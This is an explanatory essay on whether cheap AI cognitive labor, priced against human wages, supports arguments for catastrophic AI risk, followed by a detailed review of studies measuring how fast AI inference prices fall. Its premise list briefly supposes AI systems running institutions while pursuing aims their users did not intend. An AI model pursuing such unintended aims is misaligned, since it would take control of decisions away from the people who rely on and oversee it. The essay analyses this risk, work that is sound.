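# The falling cost of AI cognitive labor relative to human wages as a premise in arguments for AI risk

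## What is the argument, and what work does cheapness do in it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that employers once had to pay people to do, such as writing software, drafting reports and answering customers. The best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that it will become far more intelligent than any human, but a less familiar argument relies on its low cost instead. If an AI no more intelligent than a good professional cost a small fraction of a professional's salary, employers would have a reason to give it most of their cognitive work (roughly, whatever a person can do at a desk with a computer), including much of the work of running companies and governments.

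Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave a stark version of the idea in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or a fraction of a cent of electricity per hour. If AI matched that efficiency, a cent of power would buy medical advice or scientific research that now costs hundreds of dollars. Nobody sells AI at that price, and the brain's efficiency is evidence only that it is physically possible. Shulman expects AI to exceed human ability, but says that most of his argument requires only models at "the upper bounds of human capacity". Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AIs with human-like skills could be dangerous through sheer numbers.

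Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes further, arguing that AI might threaten humanity's survival without ever reaching human level. It also cites a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The argument from cheap labor separates the two parts of that definition, ability and price, to consider how much of the danger would remain if AI were cheaper than human workers but no better.

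### The six premises

1. AI reaches roughly human quality on most cognitive tasks and stops there.
2. The full cost of getting one acceptable result from AI falls well below the cost of paying a person for it.
3. Employers and governments therefore substitute AI for human labor on a large scale.
4. AI systems then do most cognitive work, including the work that steers institutions.
5. Those systems have aims their users did not intend, or they answer to a few people.
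6. The result is catastrophic and hard to reverse.

In premise 1, "and stops there" means that AI never becomes better than the best humans at cognitive work. This assumption of capped capability is a concession for the sake of argument, and hardly anyone offers it as a forecast. It shows which conclusions still hold if sceptics about superintelligence are right.

Premise 5 combines two dangers. One is misalignment, a technical failure in which a system pursues something other than what its developers and users wanted. The other can arise without any technical failure, when the systems do exactly what their owners tell them and there are very few owners.

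Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known model for this kind of numbered argument, and it also has six premises. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans on some set of tasks, make plans, and understand their strategic position. Cost enters in the first premise, which holds that it will become possible and "financially feasible" to build such systems. The argument from cheap labor does not assume that AI outperforms the best humans, so it depends much more on cost.

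### From a token price to the price of a report

AI models are programs that developers train by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a vast body of examples. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of chips, which AI companies buy or rent. The companies measure inference in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and publish list prices per million tokens, which are higher for output than for input.

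In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, its frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time), cost twice as much. OpenAI also charged separately for input and output tokens, at $2 and $10 per million for GPT-6 Sol and $10 and $50 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

A 6,000-word report written by Opus 5.5 is about 8,000 tokens, which cost 16 cents. The model also needs source material. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000, so twenty web pages and two papers would add 300,000 input tokens, or $1.20. Notes and drafts might take another 32,000 output tokens, or 64 cents, bringing the total to $2.00. The conversion from words to tokens is rough, because Anthropic warns that its newer models may use up to 35 percent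 more tokens for the same text, which would raise the total to $2.70.

This is the price of a single pass, but research usually goes to an agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser to carry out a task of many steps. At each step, the software normally sends the accumulated text through the model again. Thirty steps averaging 150,000 tokens each come to 4.5 million input tokens, which would cost $18 at the full rate. Anthropic discounts text that the model has recently processed. For Opus 5.5, it charges a quarter more than the input price to store the text, then a twentieth of the input price each time the model reuses it. With that discount, the whole report costs a little over $3.

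The human cost to compare with AI's is the loaded labor cost, which is everything an employer pays for an hour of work, including wages, benefits, taxes and overhead. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), US professional and related workers cost $73.94 per hour worked in March 2026, of which $50.06 was wages and salaries. The rest went to paid leave, bonuses, insurance, pensions and legally required contributions such as Social Security. Managers and business and financial staff cost $88.30. The average over all civilian workers is lower, at $49.46 in the Bureau's June figures. These figures leave out office space and equipment, so they understate the loaded cost somewhat.

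If a professional needs three eight-hour days for the same report, it costs about $1,775. The cost ratio, meaning the AI's cost for a task divided by the human labor cost of that task, is then about 0.2 percent. That ratio understates the cost of using the AI because it leaves out failures and checking. Suppose instead that a professional spends two hours checking each draft and rejects every other one. An accepted report then takes two drafts and four hours of checking, about $302 in all, and the cost ratio rises to 17 percent. Under these invented assumptions, only about $6 of the $302 goes to the AI company. A further tenfold fall in token prices would save the employer about $5 per report, while cutting an hour of checking per draft would save nearly $150.

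### Speed, copying and work without rest

Low cost is only one of the advantages that people claim for digital workers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) also lists work without fatigue, almost instant replication and the ability to operate in many places at once. Readers can easily confuse these with cheapness and count the same advantage twice.

Faster AI output costs more. Anthropic charges double its normal rate for a fast mode that produces output up to two and a half times as quickly, and half the normal rate for batch processing, which customers have to wait for. A million output tokens from Opus 5.5 therefore cost $40 in fast mode, $20 at the normal rate and $10 in a batch. An argument based on both the lowest price and the highest speed relies on a product that nobody sells. Speed would matter even if AI cost as much as human labor, because AI could make decisions faster than people could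 review them.

Copying lowers cost more directly. A firm that wants another tax lawyer has to hire someone who spent many years in education. Once an AI company has trained a model, running another copy takes only compute, and the company can spread the expense of training over all the copies. This is a large part of why AI labor can be cheap. Copying also has an effect that prices don't reflect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that systems that share a model can make correlated errors. A thousand mediocre human analysts make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a thousand copies of one model may well make the same mistake at the same time.

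AI can also work without rest, but a cost comparison may already include that advantage. Shulman multiplies the 8,760 hours in a year by $100, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, and gets close to a million dollars' worth of skilled labor from one machine that works nonstop. Labor figures already include part of the cost of human rest, since paid leave makes up $6.18 of the $73.94 that an hour of professional work costs. For the machine, continuous running spreads the cost of the hardware over more hours. Shulman puts a leading AI chip of 2024 at around $30,000. Over three years, that is $1.14 per hour before electricity if the chip runs constantly, or $5 if it runs only for office hours of 2,000 a year. A cost ratio that uses the lower figure already counts the machine's ability to work without rest, so this can't be added again as a separate reason for employers to switch. Finishing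 sooner because work continues overnight is an additional benefit that the ratio doesn't include.

### Which premises can price data support?

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. The evidence on quality comes largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a score of 41.3 percent for that model, up from 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A model that could do most cognitive tasks at human quality would score much higher. Such a large jump between successive models is no sign that progress is about to level off, so the cap in premise 1 remains an assumption.

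Price data bear directly on only part of premise 2. List prices are public and exact, and anyone can track how fast they fall for a given level of performance. But estimating the cost of an accepted result also requires failure rates and checking time, which are much harder to observe.

Premise 3 is economic. Cheapness gives employers a motive, which may not be enough. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) states the condition for an organization that minimizes its costs after allowing for risk. It replaces a person with AI on a task only if

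C′ + λR′ < C + λR

where C is the cost of having a person do the task, R is the risk that comes with it, λ is the weight the organization gives to risk, and the marks denote the same quantities for AI. Take the report again, with its saving of about $1,470. If the AI's version is one percentage point more likely to contain an error that costs the firm $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and the firm should keep the employee. The inequality is simple bookkeeping, and real employers also face laws, contracts and unions. Still, it shows how premise 2 can be true and premise 3 false.

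In the long run the pressure could be strong. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which compute can perform all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. This result is theoretical, and it assumes a level of automation that premise 3 is supposed to explain.

Premise 4 is partly economic and partly political. Shulman argues that management will be among the most attractive places to use AI because managers earn so much. On this view, a law that reserved certain decisions for humans might not change much, since a person could simply sign whatever the AI advisers proposed. That is plausible for a company under competitive pressure, but less obvious for a court or a parliament, where people care who decides as well as what the decision costs. Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends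 this argument to an economy that human preferences shape less and less as AI replaces human labor.

The price of a token does not show whether AI systems have unintended aims, which is a technical question, or how many people control them, which is a political one. A low price might even make concentrated control less likely, if it meant that everyone could afford capable AI.

Carlsmith's method shows how much the price evidence can contribute overall. Carlsmith assigned each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The result was about 5 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 percent. By the same method, someone who gave premise 2 even odds and then saw conclusive proof of it should double their probability for the whole argument. After that, more price data could raise it only if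 the data also changed their mind about another premise.

Premise 6 has the least evidence behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, including the step at which people fail to recover. They accept that a system can occupy a consequential role without outperforming humans at everything, but they don't think this shows that moderately capable systems could bring about an existential outcome. They say that showing this requires describing a credible route to a specific, permanent outcome and explaining why neither the safeguards nor the survivors could prevent it.

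## How fast has the price of a given level of AI performance fallen?

Headline estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7 percent a year to a factor of 900 a year, even though list prices are public and this should be the easiest part of premise 2 to settle. Much of the spread arises because researchers priced different things, over different months, by different methods.

The estimates need a common scale to be compared, and economists usually use logarithms. If a price falls by a factor of F in a year, its log rate is ln F. A thirteenfold fall has a log rate of 2.56. A 40 percent fall leaves 60 percent of the price, so F is 1.67 and the log rate is 0.51. For small falls, the log rate is close to the percentage fall (7 percent becomes 0.07). Log rates add up over time, so two years at the thirteenfold rate make 5.13, which is a factor of 169.

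### Three methods and a toy market

The threshold method measures the price of a fixed level of performance by finding, at each date, the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score.

A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month and averages the changes. A new model enters the calculation only in its second month on sale, when it has an earlier price to compare with. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software this way in the consumer price index.

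A hedonic index uses a regression to separate price from quality:

log p = α + βq + δ + ε

Here p is a model's price in a given month and q is its quality. The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for better models, δ takes a separate value for each month, α is a constant, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price at constant quality.

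Suppose three models, A, B and C, launch in that order a year apart, and their prices never change. Model A has a quality of 1 and costs $8 per million tokens. Model B has a quality of 2 and also costs $8. Model C has a quality of 2 and costs $1.

The matched-model index shows no fall, because no model's own price changed. The threshold method's result depends on the quality the buyer needs. A buyer who needs a quality of 2 pays $8 when B launches and $1 a year later, an eightfold fall. For a buyer who needs only a quality of 1, the same fall takes two years, or a factor of 2.8 a year. For the hedonic index, assume that one extra point of quality doubles the price across the wider market. Halving the prices of B and C adjusts for their extra point of quality, giving $8 for A, $4 for B and 50 cents for C. The geometric mean of the adjusted prices of the models on sale falls from $8 to $5.66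 after one year and $2.52 after two, or by a factor of 1.8 a year.

All of these answers are correct, but they measure different things. The matched-model index tracks prices for a customer who never switches models. The threshold method tracks them for a customer with a fixed need who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and the hedonic index tracks the average listing. The argument from cheap labor concerns employers who will switch if it saves money, so the threshold method is the most relevant to premise 2, provided that the benchmark score is a fair proxy for the work.

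### The cheapest model above a fixed score

The rule of thumb that AI gets ten times cheaper every year comes from an investor's blog post. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) tracked the price of the cheapest model scoring at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That price fell a thousandfold in three years, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in November 2021 to 6 cents for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the price fell by a factor of 62 in about 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year.

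Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), using prices from November 2021 to February 2025. They found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The slowest fall was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a coding test, where the price went from $3.25 to 12 cents per million tokens in 18 months. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, where the price went from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. The figure of roughly 900 is an annual rate extrapolated from a trend line through four models, not an observed fall. Cottier and colleagues warn that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist.

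The most quoted figure from that work is a 40-fold fall per year in the price of matching GPT-4's score on the same exam. GPT-4 scored 33 percent on this test, which has four options per question, so guessing would earn about 25 percent. Its score is therefore a weak standard for work an employer would pay for.

The choice of trend line can also change the estimate greatly. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives three halving times, all from the same data, for the cost of a given score on Aider Polyglot, another coding benchmark. Regressing cost on date yields 2.43 months, regressing date on cost yields 1.03 months, and a compromise between the two yields 1.41 months. Over a year, the cost would fall by factors of about 31, 3,200 and 360, respectively.

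A more basic weakness of price per token is that a model with cheap tokens may use far more of them, especially a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore priced whole benchmark runs in *The Price of Progress* (2026). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token any provider charged. The prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and records their prices. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics and software engineering. GPQA Diamond has the best coverage, with 138 prices for 93 models, while software engineering has only 21 prices for 19 models.

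Gundlach and colleagues then regressed the log of that cost on the score and the date. Their main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, of which they attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. With all models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. They suspect that the excluded models were built for other purposes, such as speed, and don't conclude that progress was slower in general. Prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7 in the lowest.

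Gundlach and colleagues also found that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of a fixed score fell, because each year's best model is usually larger and reasons for longer than the previous year's. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent roughly $3,000 per task to run its model o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. So AI may be expensive when it first becomes good enough for some kind of professional work, and the price of that level of work falls from there.

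The most relevant evidence comes from Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. It counts different reasoning settings and token budgets of the same model as separate options. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. A summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives annual declines by a factor of 7 to 10 for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics.

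The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages. Roodman and Bye report that it falls 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32 percent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). If the slowdown in between is even, the price falls about 350-fold in the first two years, compared with 169-fold at the average rate of thirteenfold a year. Extrapolating the average rate beyond two years would overstate further declines, since the pace by then is far below thirteenfold.

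The price can also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). An employer waiting for a particular ability to become affordable could wait a long time and then see its price drop sharply within months.

### Thirty cents to four hundredths of a cent

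The most striking example in Roodman and Bye's work is the falling price of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond. They report that OpenAI's o3, released on 31 January 2025, could achieve that score for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

The date given for o3 is that of o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. The full o3 followed in April. Zhu's price records are consistent with this, since o3-mini first appears in them in February 2025. The mistake probably comes from the full report, because Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gave the same month for o3 five days before the summary came out, and TechSpot's account of the report also gives that month.

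Either the model name or the date is therefore wrong. If the 30-cent price is for o3-mini, the price fell by a factor of about 80 per year. If it is for the full o3, the same fall took about two and a half months less, which implies a factor of about 165 per year. Either way, the example is an extreme case, with a rate far above the study's average.

OpenAI announced Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut these prices to 20 cents and $1.20 on 30 July (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). If a question with its four options takes about 200 input tokens, $0.0004 covers the input plus only 33 tokens of output at the June price, but 300 at the July price. A model that reasons at all before answering needs more than 33, so the $0.0004 figure is probably based on the July price. In that case, a factor of five out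 of the 725 came from OpenAI cutting the price of a model it was already selling.

### Indexes for the whole market

Researchers who build price indexes measure how prices changed across all models on sale, not just the cheapest adequate one, and they find much slower declines.

In an early example from the OECD, André and colleagues (2025) built quality-adjusted indicators from the characteristics, prices and providers of AI models. Zhu reports that their aggregate index, which covers text and other kinds of models, fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.88 in logs).

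Zhu's own index is the most detailed such index. It combines 21,024 list prices, for 3,208 models from 86 providers, with a capability scale that Zhu fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu used a method from educational testing. The method estimates one capability number for each model, and a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones for each benchmark. These estimates are the values that best reproduce all the scores together. Ten older benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, put models from different years on the same scale. The hedonic regression can then use capability as its measure of quality.

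From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main hedonic index fell 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40 percent a year, with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The matched-model indexes fell 0.07 a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose 0.07 a year, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models arriving at roughly the prices of the models they surpassed, as model B does in the toy market.

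A few model launches account for much of the decline. Half of the total decline occurred in February and September 2025. Zhu attributes 34 percent of the February decline to DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, and 43 percent of the September decline to GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation.

The index rose by an estimated 0.05 from January to July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Even a fall of 0.19 would be a slower decline than in 2025, when the index fell 0.81 in eleven months.

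Several of Zhu's choices affect the result. Capability is estimated with error, and handling that error differently raises the rate to as much as 0.89. Adding August 2026 raises the main estimate from 0.51 to 0.73. Zhu excluded August after seeing the data, which would normally be suspicious, but gives a convincing reason. The August prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived pages, so the set of listings changed almost completely. The models with a price in both months had a median price change of zero.

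One of Zhu's checks points to a much faster fall. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models. A hedonic price index of those models fell by 1.94 a year in logs, and by 3.07, a factor of 21, when weighted by use. The subset is small and covers one marketplace, but it suggests that an index that counts every listing equally understates the fall for the models people buy most.

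Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The data don't establish whether the price per task fell, because all twelve intervals include zero and the three versions of the index disagree about the direction of change. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month.

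### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main results on one scale.

| Study | Object | Period | Times cheaper per year | Log rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens from the cheapest model above a score | Nov 2021 – Nov 2024 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens from the cheapest model above a score | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | 9 to 900 | 2.20 to 6.80 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5 to 10 | 1.61 to 2.30 |
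| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 – mid-2026 | 13 | 2.56 |
| OECD index | Average model, adjusted for quality | Mar 2023 – Jan 2025 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens from the average listing, adjusted for capability | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Zhu, matched-model | Tokens from the same model over time | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The widest gap to explain is between Emberson and Roodman's 2.56 and Zhu's 0.51. The difference between the cheapest model and the average listing accounts for only a little of it. In the same data, Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by 0.46 a year for models better than the median of January 2025, and by 0.84 for models in what was then the top quarter. Both rates are less than a third of Emberson and Roodman's.

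Part of the remaining difference between the estimates probably comes from what was priced. Zhu measured the price of tokens, while Emberson and Roodman measured the cost of getting a result. A strong new model can often match an old score with little reasoning, and the price per token doesn't reflect that saving. The newest and best models, however, use more tokens for each answer, so their cost per result falls more slowly than their price per token. This is one reason Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines than Cottier and colleagues.

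The age of the performance level matters too. Zhu's lower threshold was the median of the models on sale in January 2025. Half of those models already exceeded it, so it was an old level from the start, and prices for old levels fall slowly. Emberson and Roodman's late rate of 32 percent a quarter is only 1.54 a year in natural logs. Zhu's period also begins after the steep price declines of 2023 and 2024.

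How much each of these contributes is still unknown. A per-task index with good token counts could settle the question, but Zhu's covers only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given score in Emberson and Roodman's data for the same months. Zhu accepts that the index can't test their result. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses per-task costs measured by Artificial Analysis to estimate that the price of a given level of performance in August 2026 was about a thirtieth of the price a year earlier. This is in line with the faster estimates, but it lacks statistical checks like Zhu's.

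For the argument from cheap labor, the most defensible estimate seems to be that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year for an employer who is free to switch models and whose work resembles the benchmarks. An employer who stays with the same model should expect almost no decline until the provider cuts its price.

### Leaked test questions and unpublished discounts

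All of the quality-adjusted estimates depend on benchmark scores, which can overstate a model's ability. If test questions leak into the training data of later models, a problem researchers call contamination, those models can score well without the matching ability. A small, cheap model can then pass the threshold, and the measured price of that performance level falls even though the price of the ability has not. Appenzeller acknowledged this problem in 2024 and added that developers may train on the MMLU benchmark on purpose.

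Zhu was able to check nine of the ten anchor benchmarks for signs of leaked questions. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if questions had leaked, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it lowered the estimated yearly log rate of decline. Under Zhu's main treatment of measurement error, the rate fell by 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Under two other treatments, it fell by 0.40 and 0.51, more than half of the decline in each case.

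The rate can change while the ranking of models stays the same, because a hedonic index uses the distances between models. If a suspect benchmark doubles the apparent gap between two models, their order doesn't change, but the index shows twice the improvement. Without the six benchmarks, the rate is between 0.34 and 0.38 under all three treatments, or about 30 percent a year. Threshold studies have had no comparable audit, so some of the fall they measure may be due to contamination, and nobody has estimated how much.

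The direction of the error from using list prices is harder to guess, because large customers negotiate discounts that they rarely disclose. The prices these customers paid fell faster than Zhu's index if the discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank. Zhu also leaves out published discounts, such as those for batch processing and for text the model has recently processed.

That last discount has become important. Woolf reports that such reused text accounts for 96 to 99 percent of "total token expenditure" when agents write code. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the main prices of Fable 5 but cut the price of reused text from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Woolf estimates that this lowered the cost of using the model by 70 to 75 percent. That is right if "expenditure" means money spent. If it means the number of tokens, the saving is smaller because the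 other tokens cost much more. For example, it is about 44 percent with 97 percent reused text, 2 percent new input and 1 percent output. Zhu's price would not have changed, because it blends three parts ordinary input with one part output and leaves out reused text.

Most of the price cuts that Woolf lists came after the period Zhu studied. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and $2 and $10 for its successor in September. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many models, reported in October that the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3 percent of its April level. That average depends on which models customers chose, and some may have moved to weaker ones. Still, it makes the seven flat months that Zhu found look more like a pause than the end of the decline.

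### Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye argue that no other transformative technology has become cheaper as fast as AI. They estimate that AI's price has fallen 4 times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as that of compute, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity.

These multiples are easy to misread because they are ratios of logarithmic rates. According to TechSpot, batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024. That is a logarithmic rate of 0.14 a year, and AI's rate of 2.56 is 18 times as high. As yearly percentages, battery prices fell by about 13 percent and AI prices by 92 percent. The other multiples imply yearly falls of about 47 percent for DNA sequencing, 35 percent for compute and 5 percent for electricity.

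The series cover different periods. The electricity series covers the century to 1973, the compute series ends in 2001, and the AI data begin in 2023, with rougher estimates for earlier years. The price of a new technology may fall faster at first than it does later, as the price of a given performance level does in Emberson and Roodman's data. Battery prices are still falling, but McCarthy (2026), in *Chart*, reports a drop of only 8 percent in 2025, to $108 per kilowatt-hour of capacity.

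The choice of AI index matters even more. The $108 is an average price across battery packs for a kilowatt-hour of capacity, which is the same quantity every year, while Emberson and Roodman's figure tracks the lowest price of reaching a given test score. An index of the whole AI market is arguably a fairer counterpart to an average battery price, and using one can change the ranking. At the OECD index's rate of 0.88, the price of AI still fell faster than that of DNA sequencing, at 0.64. At Zhu's rate of 0.51, it fell more slowly than that of DNA sequencing and only slightly faster than that of compute, at 0.43.

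## Why has the price fallen, and could the fall stop?

An AI company's cost of producing an answer depends on the cost of an hour of chip time, the number of tokens the chips process in that hour, and the number of tokens the answer takes. The company then adds a markup. Engineers and competitors have been working on all four factors, and some have much more room to improve than others.

### Sharing a chip

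A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) from memory and do a multiplication and an addition with every weight in use. The slower step, reading or arithmetic, limits how fast the model can write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with about a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read them once.

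That reading takes as long for a hundred customers as for several hundred, so providers process many requests together, a technique called batching. Suppose each customer sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. In Epoch AI's idealized model, the rack finishes a batch of 100 customers in about 0.92 seconds and a batch of 869 in about 1.30 seconds. Nearly nine times the work takes only 42 percent longer, so the cost per token falls by a factor of six. Above 869 customers, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and larger batches no longer reduce the cost per token. For requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the batch reaches this limit at only 130 customers.

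Lower numerical precision reduces the amount of data that has to be read. The weights fill 500 gigabytes at four bits each, but at 16 bits they would fill 2,000 gigabytes and take four times as long to read. Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

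Agents benefit most from caching. When the software resends an agent's history, a provider that has kept the earlier calculations doesn't have to repeat them. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on NVIDIA's B300 chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis. With 384 sessions running at once, the system found about 92 percent of the input in its cache. This helps explain how Anthropic can sell reused text at a large discount.

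### Smaller models and shorter answers

The cost of a token rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights the model uses to produce it. One way developers reduce that number is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. They also train small models on far more text than would minimize the cost of training a model to a given score. This makes training more expensive but lowers the cost of every later answer.

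GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Llama 3.2 3B, which passed the same MMLU threshold three years later at a thousandth of the price, has about 3 billion. It is more than fifty times smaller, so all the other causes together account for the remaining factor of nearly 20 in the price drop.

Developers can also reduce computation by building a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into groups and sends each token through just a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights and activates 49 billion, or 3 percent, so it does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic per token that it would with every weight active. The saving is smaller when comparing models of equal quality, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion weights would presumably perform better. The chips still have to hold the whole model in memory.

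A model that reaches the same answer with half as much reasoning halves the output bill at the same price per token. Nobody seems to have published an annual rate for this saving. Gundlach and colleagues found that frontier models have become more expensive to run, which suggests that longer reasoning more than cancels out the saving for the newest models.

### Better chips

The computing power a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report led by Google DeepMind on how AI might develop beyond human level. Recent chips have improved faster at running AI models. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300, using four-bit numbers, delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 on one model. The two chips came out about three years apart, so performance per dollar multiplied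 by around 2.3 each year, although lower precision and better software account for some of the gain.

The manufacturer, NVIDIA, claims larger gains, but its figures are best cases. It advertises a cost per token 35 times lower for its GB300 systems than for the H100's generation. The trade site IT-Online also repeats the company's claim that software updates alone sped up some workloads by up to five times in four months.

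Raw arithmetic capacity understates how much chips have improved for running agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when agents carry long histories. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore grew about 1.8 times. The rest of the growth comes from companies buying more computing power, which does not by itself lower its price.

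### How much of the fall is competition?

Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Providers of the same model compete mainly on price and speed, so the lowest price should be close to the cost of running it.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from shrinking markups. They compared the mid-2025 prices of old and new models, all running on current hardware, so better chips could not explain the differences. Within a given band of scores, the price of the cheapest open models fell by a factor of 7 to 28 for each later year of release. Regressions on a wider set of models gave a factor of only 3 to 4. They settled on an estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, and attributed much of the steeper price fall among all models, including proprietary ones, to competition.

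Genewein and colleagues take the low end of that range. They multiply a threefold yearly gain in inference algorithms by the 1.5-fold gain in chips and round the result down to estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A projection this long is very sensitive to the rate. At threefold a year, the same job would still cost about $17,000 after ten years.

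They also give reasons why spending might not fall so far. Useful work may require larger models, and developers may keep much of the new capacity for their own research. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it.

Measured in natural logs, improvements in chips and algorithms together account for a price fall of 1.50 a year. That nearly matches the slowest of the threshold estimates, a fivefold annual fall (1.61), but leaves about 40 percent of Emberson and Roodman's thirteenfold fall (2.56) unexplained. Genewein and colleagues attribute the difference to competition and to better ways of serving models. Any part that comes from competition must end once the markups are gone. A company with a 50 percent gross margin can halve its price only once before it reaches cost, which is about three months of decline at the thirteenfold rate.

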